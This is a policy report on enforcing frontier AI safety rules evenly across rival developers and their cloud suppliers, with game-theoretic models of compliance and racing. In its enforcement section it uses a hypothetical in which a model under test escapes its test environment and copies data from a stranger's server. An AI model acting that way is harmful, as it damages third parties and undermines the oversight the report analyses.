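# Can Safety Rules Be Enforced Uniformly Across Competing AI Developers and Their Cloud Suppliers?

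## Who builds frontier AI, who supplies the computing, and what enforcement involves

Frontier AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. A few rival companies train them. In the last few years, governments have begun to place safety duties on these companies through laws in California, New York and the European Union, and through the Accord, a voluntary White House agreement of September 2026. It is unclear whether anyone can apply such duties evenly, so that a company that takes them seriously does not fall behind one that ignores them. The answer depends a good deal on who the companies are and where they get their computing.

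Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define frontier models as highly capable models, trained on broad data, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They concede that the definition is too loose for a statute. Here, a frontier developer means a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day.

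### The developers, and some terms

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are standalone companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Google and Meta are older technology companies that build models alongside their other businesses. xAI, the maker of Grok, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. In China, the large internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent train advanced models, as do younger firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The best-known European developer is Mistral, in Paris.

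More is publicly known about Anthropic's suppliers than about OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before listing on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported a value of about $2 trillion at listing.

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Developers measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Lawmakers have used thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to identify the models that concern them. A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 such chips running at full speed would reach 10^26 in about twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

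A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer can change the framework. An external auditor is an outside organization that checks whether the developer does what the law or its own framework requires.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the finished model. Nobody can recall such a model after release, so an order to the developer to suspend it comes too late. Several of the Chinese developers publish their models this way.

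### Who supplies the computing

Training a frontier model takes data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Developers often rent them because the upfront cost is very large and big operators have economies of scale, according to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of a $600 billion cloud market, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*. Oracle has also become a major supplier to AI developers.

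Computing also comes from specialist firms, which the trade calls neoclouds, and from former cryptocurrency miners who already have land and power. These suppliers can often bring capacity online sooner than Amazon or Microsoft, which have backlogs, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes a reported $45 billion deal between Anthropic and one such firm, Nscale, for 460 megawatts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, covers a six-year contract with Volta, which had only just launched. A rule that bound only the three giants would not cover any of these suppliers.

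Developers get their computing in one of three ways. One is to rent it all from a single supplier, as OpenAI did from Microsoft until a June 2024 deal brought in Oracle, according to IT Pro's *Oracle is reaping the rewards of OpenAI’s compute power spending spree*. This arrangement is convenient for an enforcer who wants a supplier's help, because one company holds the usage records for everything the developer trains. None of the large American developers now rents from only one supplier.

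OpenAI and Anthropic each rent computing from several suppliers at once, so each supplier sees only part of what the developer does. OpenAI signed an agreement with Amazon in 2025, and it describes Stargate, its data-centre programme, as a set of partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, alongside continued cloud services from Microsoft. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Taps AWS in $38 Billion Cloud Partnership Deal* give the size of the Oracle and Microsoft contracts. According to ABI Research, OpenAI's 2026 funding round added commitments to 2 gigawatts of capacity for training and 3 gigawatts for running models. Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion through 2045, and it can back out of very little of that.

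Google, Meta and xAI work mainly in data centres that they or their parent companies own, so no outsider keeps records of their computing use or can cut them off. Heim and colleagues would treat these in-house operations as compute providers, so that a company could not escape a supplier's duties by calling its usage internal. The company would still be reporting on its own use.

The suppliers also own parts of the developers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives the stakes that Anthropic projected for Amazon and Google two days before its listing, and Microsoft has long been among OpenAI's largest backers. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic and owns one of its rivals. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, puts the expected rent at $3.1 billion a month by the end of the year.

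The main ties, as of November 2026:

| Developer | Computing comes from | Who owns the data centres | Suppliers and chipmakers with a stake | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google ($121.3bn), SpaceX ($120.5bn), Amazon ($110bn), Fluidstack ($50bn), Microsoft ($44.9bn), Lambda ($41.3bn), others | Its suppliers | Amazon (14.7%), Google (13.7%); also Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | The Indian Express; Asianet Newsable; The Korea Times |
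| OpenAI | Oracle ($300bn), Microsoft ($250bn), Amazon ($38bn), CoreWeave, others | Mainly its suppliers and partners | Microsoft, among others | Built In; MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East; OpenAI |
| Google | Mainly itself | Google | None of note; itself an investor in Anthropic | The Indian Express; Asianet Newsable |
| Meta | Mainly itself | Meta | None of note | Heim and colleagues |
| xAI | Mainly its parent, SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX owns it | LB.ua |
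| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent | Mainly themselves | The companies themselves | None of note | Heim and colleagues |

The dollar figures are multi-year commitments over different periods, so they show only roughly who depends on whom. Even reports on the same prospectus differ. *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, puts the minimum owed to Google at $114.5 billion through 2033.

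A cloud supplier can also own part of a developer without controlling it. Amazon and Google hold non-voting Anthropic shares, while a company belonging to the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer. The commercial ties look stronger. Anthropic owes Amazon its $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only for a material breach by Amazon. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. All three also build or sell competing models.

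The distinction between renting and owning a data centre is becoming less clear. Anthropic now helps to design data centres that other companies will build and operate, and it buys chips and cooling equipment for them directly. CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports* describes a deal worth about $3.4 billion in which the company also bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators. If a developer supplies its own machines, how much the data centre's owner can tell about its work will depend on their contract.

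### Enforcement in four steps

Enforcing a rule takes a requirement, a way to notice a breach, a decision that a breach has occurred, and a sanction. Anderljung and colleagues instead divide the work into setting standards, giving regulators visibility, and ensuring compliance. This report splits compliance into a decision and a sanction because different bodies may be responsible for each, and either can go wrong alone.

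California, New York and the European Union have each passed some version of a law requiring developers to report serious incidents to a government agency within a fixed number of days. A developer might still keep quiet if a model under test got out of its test environment and copied data from a stranger's server.

A requirement to report serious incidents must specify who has to report, what counts as serious, when the reporting period begins and who receives the report. A company just below the law's threshold for a covered developer doesn't have to report, even if its model did exactly the same thing as a covered developer's. If the law defines "serious" as deaths or very large financial losses, an incident in which data was copied may not qualify, and a developer that didn't report it would then have broken no rule.

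A failure to report is harder to notice, because a developer that has hidden an incident looks the same to the agency as one that has had none. The agency needs a second source, such as the owner of the server, an employee, an auditor, or perhaps the cloud supplier. A know-your-customer rule, which requires a supplier to identify its customers and keep records about them, could help connect the intrusion to a company, but it would not show what the model had done. It would also be of little help where the developer owns the data centre.

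In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered this step the weak one in the existing rules. Governments relied largely on what companies chose to report, and neither the American executive order then in force nor the EU's draft AI Act provided practical ways to check those reports, such as random spot checks.

Once the agency hears of the incident, someone has to decide whether the developer broke the law. The developer may say that its staff thought the intrusion was a routine software fault until after the deadline, or that the data were already public. Judging such claims requires access to internal logs, people who can interpret them, and the legal authority to make the finding binding.

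The sanction is then a fine, a court order, or the loss of a government contract or the right to offer a model. A company can lose that right quickly. In June 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models.

A sanction deters a company more when the company's breaches are more likely to be detected. Suppose the fine for hiding an incident is $1 million. A developer that thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught faces an expected fine of $100,000. Under the same law, a rival that puts its chance at 50%, because it has several outside suppliers and employees who are more likely to talk, faces an expected fine of $500,000.

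### Five premises

People who propose monitoring these companies and enforcing safety rules evenly among them rely on five premises, though few state all five.

1. Developers will comply if they can count on their rivals to do the same. Anthropic's prospectus offers some support for the conditional part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes it to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow the pace of development only if the whole industry does.
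2. The rules cover the right companies and models, meaning those that could actually cause the harm, wherever they are and however they release their models.
3. An enforcer can observe breaches, and has a similar chance of observing them at each developer.
4. Cloud suppliers will help impartially. They would have to report on a customer, or cut it off, in the same way whether they own part of it, compete with it or depend on its rent. For developers that work in-house there is no independent supplier to ask, and more rests on direct inspection.
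5. The enforcer treats like cases alike, whatever the company's size, nationality or standing with the government of the day.

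## What "uniform" enforcement can mean

A rule can have the same wording for everyone and still work very unevenly. Whether an enforcer has treated two developers alike depends on what one compares. People who call for uniform rules don't always say which comparison they mean, and an enforcer who makes treatment more equal by one comparison can make it less equal by another.

Six senses of "uniform", applied to a duty to report serious incidents:

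| Sense | It holds for two developers when | It fails when, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Same written duty | The same legal text applies to both | One has 15 days to report and the other has 30 |
| Same coverage | Both fall under the rule if both do what the rule is about | One sits just below a size threshold and owes no report |
| Same substantive standard | Both face the same limit on the risk they may impose on others | Each decides for itself what counts as serious |
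| Same detection probability | The same breach has the same chance of reaching the enforcer | Only one has an outside supplier who might notice |
| Same sanction for the same breach | The same breach costs both the same sum, or the same permission | One pays $1 million and the other $10 million for the same silence |
| Same burden relative to size | Compliance and fines take the same share of each company's revenue | Both need the same three lawyers, and one has a hundredth of the revenue |

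### Each developer follows its own framework

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law lists ten topics for the framework, such as how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities and how it secures unreleased models, but the developer supplies the content.

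Suppose developer A promises not to release any model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon until outside testers have spent a month trying to break its safeguards. Developer B promises "appropriate mitigations". Both then release similar models after a week of testing. A, which promised more, has broken the law and B probably hasn't, though the public faces the same danger from each. Both have the same written duty and maximum fine, but they must meet different safety standards.

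This gives developers a reason to promise less. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest. Her main example is Anthropic, which published a separate, thinner compliance document just before SB 53 took effect and left its more detailed policy voluntary. One company is weak evidence of convergence, but the incentive seems real. A developer may also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

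Precise promises are easier to enforce, too. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Drew reported this as a breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

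There was no such number to check in a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A vague framework therefore makes a breach harder to establish, as well as allowing more risk.

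A common minimum standard would help. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary code that companies can use to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework, so presumably a company could not satisfy the code by keeping very modest promises. But each signatory still sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the standard is only partly common.

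The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's looser approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher partly agrees and would leave the technical standards to an expert body. Nobody has yet set up such a body for AI, but American law takes this approach to company accounts, where the nonprofit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it.

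### Fixed fines and percentage fines

A uniform fine can be the same dollar amount for every developer or the same percentage of each developer's revenue. Suppose two developers, one with revenue of $500 million and the other with $50 billion, hide the same kind of incident. A fixed fine of $1 million, which the law firm Steptoe says is the most California can seek per violation, would be 0.2% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.002% of the larger one's. A fine of 3% of revenue would be the same burden relative to size, but the smaller company would pay $15 million and the larger one $1.5 billion.

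If two companies pay the same fine, it is the same share of revenue for both only when their revenues are equal or the fine is zero. So no regime that fines companies with different revenues can satisfy all six senses of "uniform" at once.

Setting the sanction at 3% of revenue for both companies removes that contradiction, but compliance still burdens them unequally. If a proper programme of safety tests costs $20 million whoever runs it, meeting the same standard takes 4% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.04% of the larger one's. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments could subsidise compliance for smaller organisations, which would narrow the gap without lowering the standard. Closing it completely would mean subsidising nearly every fixed cost, which seems unlikely.

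The EU combines the two kinds of fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the €15 million cap applies and is a larger share of turnover, such as 15% for a company with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission has to consider proportionality and the gravity of the breach, so actual fines could be gentler on small companies.

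It is also unclear whether a fine should scale with the whole company or only its AI business. Google earns most of its revenue from things other than AI models, so a percentage of its total turnover would far exceed the same percentage for a standalone developer with an equally large AI business. Using total turnover makes more sense if the fine is meant to be large enough for the company to feel than if it is meant to match the harm.

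### Rented and owned data centres

Suppose again that one developer has a 10% chance of being caught hiding an incident and another has a 50% chance. They are the same size, and their chances differ only because the first owns its data centres while the second rents from a supplier who might notice.

The enforcer could fine the owner five times as much. That would restore equal deterrence, but the two companies would then pay different sums for the same breach because of where they keep their computers. Alternatively, the enforcer could inspect the owner often enough to raise its chance of being caught to 50%. This puts a heavier burden on the owner, but it seems fairer because the extra inspections go where the enforcer would otherwise see least.

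A government can also treat developers that rent computing and those that own it more evenly by placing no duties on suppliers. The treatment is more even only because the enforcer then knows less about the developers that rent. American states have so far mostly taken this approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, describes a California bill, SB 1047, that would have put know-your-customer duties on the operators of computing clusters. The governor vetoed it in 2024. California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers.

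All of this assumes that a supplier can see something useful about what a model does. The percentages are invented, and if suppliers see very little, the gap is already small.

### Stricter safeguards for more capable models

Anderljung and colleagues propose a single protocol that ties the release of a model to its assessed risk. If severe harm is extremely unlikely, the model needs no extra restrictions. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer keeps the model's parameters away from high-risk parties and watches for new evidence, perhaps for 12 months. If the model poses some severe risks but also has safe uses, the developer adds safeguards such as identifying customers and prohibiting certain applications. If nobody can reliably control the severe risks, the developer doesn't release the model.

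Under this protocol, one developer could be selling its chatbot freely while a rival has to lock up a model that cost far more to train. Both meet the same substantive standard if that means a limit on risk, but not if it means a list of measures. A limit on risk seems the better reading, since locking up the harmless chatbot as well would protect nobody. But the burden then no longer follows company size, and a small company with a very capable model carries more of it than a large company with a mediocre one.

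The protocol also depends on measuring the risk, which developers currently usually do themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

Outsiders may disagree with the developer's measurement. In July 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to have reached the "critical" cybersecurity level in the company's own framework. The framework requires safeguards for that level to be in place before development continues. If one developer classes such a model as critical and a rival does not, the same rule produces different safeguards for the same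 risk.

Anderljung and colleagues want tests that work the same way across models and leave as little as possible to the evaluator's judgment. In 2023, they thought existing methods lacked many of the features they wanted. Without such tests, a risk-based rule can be applied only as evenly as developers assess themselves.

### Strictness, harmonisation and proportionality

Rules can be uniform and still be weak. A fine of zero is the same sanction and the same burden for everyone, and a rule that requires nothing is trivially uniform in all six senses. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch", which described how much the bill demanded, not how evenly it would be applied. Similarly, a perfect compliance record across the industry might only mean that the rules are easy to meet.

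Harmonisation means making the laws of different jurisdictions alike. California and the EU could adopt identical laws and enforce them differently, and a single state could evenly enforce a law unlike any other. CSIS found that the nine frameworks it compared share a core: developers should assess risks, reduce them, and write and publish a safety framework. The frameworks differ in which companies, models and harms they cover.

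Rules with identical wording may still cover different models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that two states could count training compute differently. One might include the compute used for failed training runs or for generating artificial training data, and the other might not. The same model could then fall under the rule in one state but not the other.

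Harmonising state and federal rules can also leave two developers with different written duties under the same law. SB 53 allows California to designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and each developer may then choose which of the two to follow.

Proportionality can refer to risk or to company size. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* ties the detail of documentation to risk and also allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies, including exemptions from some reporting.

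A small company with a dangerous model is a hard case, because the model's risk justifies more scrutiny than a company of that size would otherwise get. SB 53 only partly addresses this. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report critical incidents, but only large ones must write and follow a framework. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it may then need to pass more legislation.

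### The arguments for equal and for different treatment

The simplest argument for a uniform standard is that a developer's size makes no difference to the people its model harms. A common standard would also remove the competitive advantage of promising less. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's earlier policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". Common reporting also makes companies easier to compare. California's legislature found that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent enough and called for mandatory, standardised ones.

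Still, equal rules may suit the largest companies best. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go further than SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that this could help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI's motives are hard to judge from outside, and a stricter law might be a good idea whatever they are. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can increase the power of incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise, and they want governments to keep burdens low, particularly for developers with fewer resources.

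Ball and Ramakrishnan would decide which companies the rules cover by looking at the company itself, such as its annual spending on AI research, rather than at any particular model. They think frontier AI is more like banking, where requirements often depend on the size of the institution, than like the drug industry. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has already shipped does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. Some of frontier AI's risks, such as a saboteur on the staff or the theft of a secret training method, don't come from a model at all.

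A high spending threshold would also spare startups and let a government with few technical experts concentrate on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose using dangerous capabilities to decide which developers are covered, since developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities. The same worry applies less strongly to the risk-based protocol of Anderljung and colleagues, because an enforcer can order a company that is already covered to run the tests.

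The company-based approach gives up equal coverage. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. They seem right to reply that the law already has ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, the trick would be obvious.

They have more trouble with the possibility that dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, because a company outside the rules could then do great harm. They admit they have no "very good answer" for regulating those models, though they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

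The two approaches are compatible. A company's size could determine whether it has to test and report, and the assessed risk could determine which safeguards it needs. Where the possible harm is mass death, the limit on risk should probably be the same for every developer, and smaller developers should get relief through subsidies and simpler paperwork rather than permission to run larger risks. A small developer that still could not afford the safeguards would have to hold its model back.

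## Why each developer's compliance depends on its rivals

A developer that spends a month testing a model before release loses a month of sales. It probably loses little else if its rivals also test for a month, but if they don't, some of its customers may switch to a rival's newer model before its own is ready. The first premise, that developers will comply if their rivals do, is therefore plausible, but it depends on how likely each developer is to get caught and how much a developer could gain by cheating alone.

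### When compliance pays

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice, in which people offend if they expect to gain more than they would by using their time and money differently. A company that cares only about money is deterred by the expected sanction, pF, where p is the probability of detection and F is the sanction.

Tests, staff and delays cost a developer some amount, C, whatever its rivals do. It also loses business to any rivals that ignore the rule. Let M be the business it would lose if none of them complied, and q the share of rivals that do comply. If the loss shrinks steadily as more rivals comply, it comes to M(1 − q), and the developer complies when

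C + M(1 − q) ≤ pF

Becker's reasoning accounts for C and pF. Competition adds M(1 − q), the only term in the condition that depends on what other companies do.

Suppose two developers of the same size face the same rule. Complying costs $50 million, and a developer that complies alone loses another $400 million in business. The sanction is $1,500 million, far above California's $1 million. In millions of dollars, each developer then compares these sums:

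| | If the rival complies | If the rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | 50 | 450 |
| Expected sanction for not complying, at a 20% chance of detection | 300 | 300 |
| Expected sanction for not complying, at a 3% chance of detection | 45 | 45 |

When both developers have a 20% chance of getting caught, two outcomes are stable. If both comply, neither wants to stop, because stopping would save 50 but bring an expected penalty of 300. If both ignore the rule, neither wants to start complying, because that would cost 450 to avoid an expected penalty of 300. Both would be better off complying together, so each has a lot to gain from a credible assurance that the other will comply.

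Now suppose the first developer's chance of getting caught falls to 3%, perhaps because it moves its training to its own data centre, where there is no supplier to notice a breach. It stops complying even though its rival still complies, because 50 is more than 45. Once it stops, the rival stops too, even though the rival's own chance of getting caught is still 20%, because 450 is more than 300.

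In the same way, strong detection at one company can lead others to comply. Above a 30% chance of detection, a developer complies whatever its rival does, because 30% of 1,500 is 450. If an enforcer raised one developer's chance of detection above 30% and left the other's at 20%, both would comply. With more companies, each developer's decision depends on the share of its rivals that comply. A developer with five rivals and a 20% chance of getting caught would comply if at least two of them did.

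Under the condition, halving the chance of detection is exactly as harmful as halving the sanction. Becker reports that people with judicial experience generally thought a change in the probability mattered more, though he knew of no prominent theory explaining why. If they were right, and if companies respond as people do, poor detection is worse than calculated here.

### What the condition leaves out

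A company that hides an incident may also lose customers' trust, pay damages to people its model harmed, or lose staff who joined because of its safety record. Even small costs of this kind matter when a developer is close to indifferent between complying and breaching. If they added an expected $10 million to the cost of a breach, the first developer would keep complying at a 3% chance of detection, because a breach would cost it an expected $55 million and bring a benefit of only $50million. These added costs would have to reach $150 million to persuade a developer facing a 20% chance of detection to comply alone.

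A more serious omission is what a company gains by cheating while its rival complies. In a market of two, much of the $400 million that the honest company loses would presumably go to the cheat. If the cheat gained more than $250 million, cheating would pay even at a 20% chance of detection, and mutual compliance would no longer be stable. If it gained all $400 million, the enforcer would need at least a 30% chance of detection to keep either company compliant. Learning that a rival complies is then less reassuring, because it also means that a company could take the rival's customers by cheating.

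So the first premise holds only when the sanction outweighs both the cost of complying and the profit from cheating alone.

### The race to be first

The companies may be competing to build the first very powerful AI, as well as for this year's customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race with no enforcer and no fines. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

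How much a team minds losing depends on its "enmity", e. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level s, which is the probability of avoiding disaster. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its own safety level Δ below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is how much it loses when a rival wins safely instead of it. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that safe, up to a maximum of 1, before the runner-up has a reason to overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling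 the lead cuts that chance to 40%.

With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. When µ and the enmity e are both 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers that chance from 67% to about 42%.

They also found, to their surprise, that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. Two fully hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, have a 50% chance of disaster rather than 67%. This suggests that an inspector should not reveal how far along each developer is. It isn't an argument against checking whether developers follow safety rules, since that is a different kind of information.

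The model exaggerates in at least one way, by assuming a single prize and a single winner. Real developers release new AI models every few months, and several make money at once. The model's chances of disaster depend on that assumption and on invented values of µ and e, so only the direction in which those chances change is informative. But the idea that a developer's caution depends on its lead has since appeared in the companies' own policies.

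### How developers have behaved

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety framework so that its decision to pause development depends partly on its rivals. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped a pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

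Other developers had already made their safety commitments conditional on what their rivals did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change and stay more protective than that rival. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) warned that the company's adoption of its measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

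Public safety, as well as lost sales, can be a reason for such clauses. If a rival has already released a model that can help someone build a weapon, restricting access to another equally capable model protects fewer people. A developer that cared only about public safety might therefore also make its most expensive safeguards conditional on what its rivals do.

It is harder to tell whether the companies would keep their promises if everyone else did. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. For most of that time, nobody could fine them for it, so pF was close to zero. The condition predicts that a company in that position will drop any costly promise, whatever its rivals do. The record is therefore decent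 evidence for ARI's view that standards should be mandatory, but it gives little reason to think that assurances about rivals would be enough.

Developers do sometimes hold back on their own. Anthropic gave only a limited set of trusted partners access to a preview of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. This presumably lost the company sales. But Mythos was a significant leap in those abilities, so Anthropic had a lead and could risk losing some of it. The race model predicts the most caution in that situation. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to a small group first, but at the US government's request.

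In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to restrain development of the most advanced systems until researchers better understood the dangers. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, quickly endorsed it, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reported that Altman also backed Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to developers.

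Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

An enforced rule could still work with one holdout. In the earlier example, if four rivals complied and one refused, complying would cost a developer 130, while refusing would carry an expected sanction of 300. A voluntary slowdown has no sanction to outweigh that cost. Endorsing an essay required no sacrifice from Altman or Musk, so their replies are little evidence of what either company would do once slowing down became expensive.

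### Do the leaders want to burden smaller rivals?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, and some developers of open-weight models have objected that the leading developers want common rules mainly to keep competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

Officials have raised it as well. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that the companies seemed to be "asking for barriers to entry", according to NDTV Profit. He added, "That sure sounds like moat digging." In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

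It is reasonable to suspect that a large AI developer supports binding safety rules because it expects to lose little by them, since a fixed cost of testing hurts a small company more. The large developer could also sincerely want assurance that its rivals will be careful. Either motive would lead it to ask for binding rules, so the request is weak evidence of which motive it has.

The kind of rule a company asks for is more informative. If it wanted to burden small competitors, it would favour duties that applied to them. In mid-2026 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent tests before release and a single body to set standards and restrict dangerous models. All three plans were aimed at a small class of the most powerful models. A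 law that followed them could leave most startups alone, which answers much of the objection.

A body that can restrict dangerous models could also stop a small company from releasing its first model to match those of its larger rivals. This risk depends largely on who runs the body and whether newcomers can get their models tested as quickly as incumbents can.

Limiting the duties to the largest companies also weakens the assurance those companies want, because any capable developer outside the rule can take business from those it covers. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, head of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, testified that US models' lead over foreign ones had fallen from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. A six-month pause binding only the American leaders could use up that lead. Small domestic rivals that were further behind would matter less.

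Most small AI companies don't train frontier models. They adapt someone else's model for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a preprint by Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and others, uses a game-theoretic model to show that a weak rule applied only to companies of this kind can leave the final product less safe than no rule at all.

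A safety rule can backfire because each company's effort partly replaces the other's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model developer contributes 6 units of safety to a product and the company adapting the model contributes 4, for a total of 10. A new rule requires the second company to ensure a total of at least 9. The developer knows that its customer must make up any shortfall, so it cuts its contribution to 3. The customer raises its contribution to 6, and the total falls from 10 to 9. In one of the preprint's worked cases, with one developer and three specialist companies, the rule backfires in two of the three specialists' markets.

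Duties on both kinds of company can prevent this. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by one of the researchers, explains that well-chosen minimum standards act as a commitment device, since each company can invest in safety knowing that the other must too. In some versions of the model, both companies also make more money. The researchers didn't measure the effect of any actual law, so nobody knows how large the problem is in practice. Still, their result is a reason to put duties on large model developers, which would also spare the small companies most of the cost. Relieving the large developers of these duties and relying on their customers would be riskier.

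### Antitrust law and agreements to delay

Rivals could also try to assure each other directly, by agreeing to test for longer or release later. American antitrust law makes that risky. It restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and courts treat some kinds, such as price-fixing, as unlawful "per se", meaning regardless of any benefit. Just Security warns that an agreement to limit new model releases could look like a restraint on output, and so might be unlawful per se.

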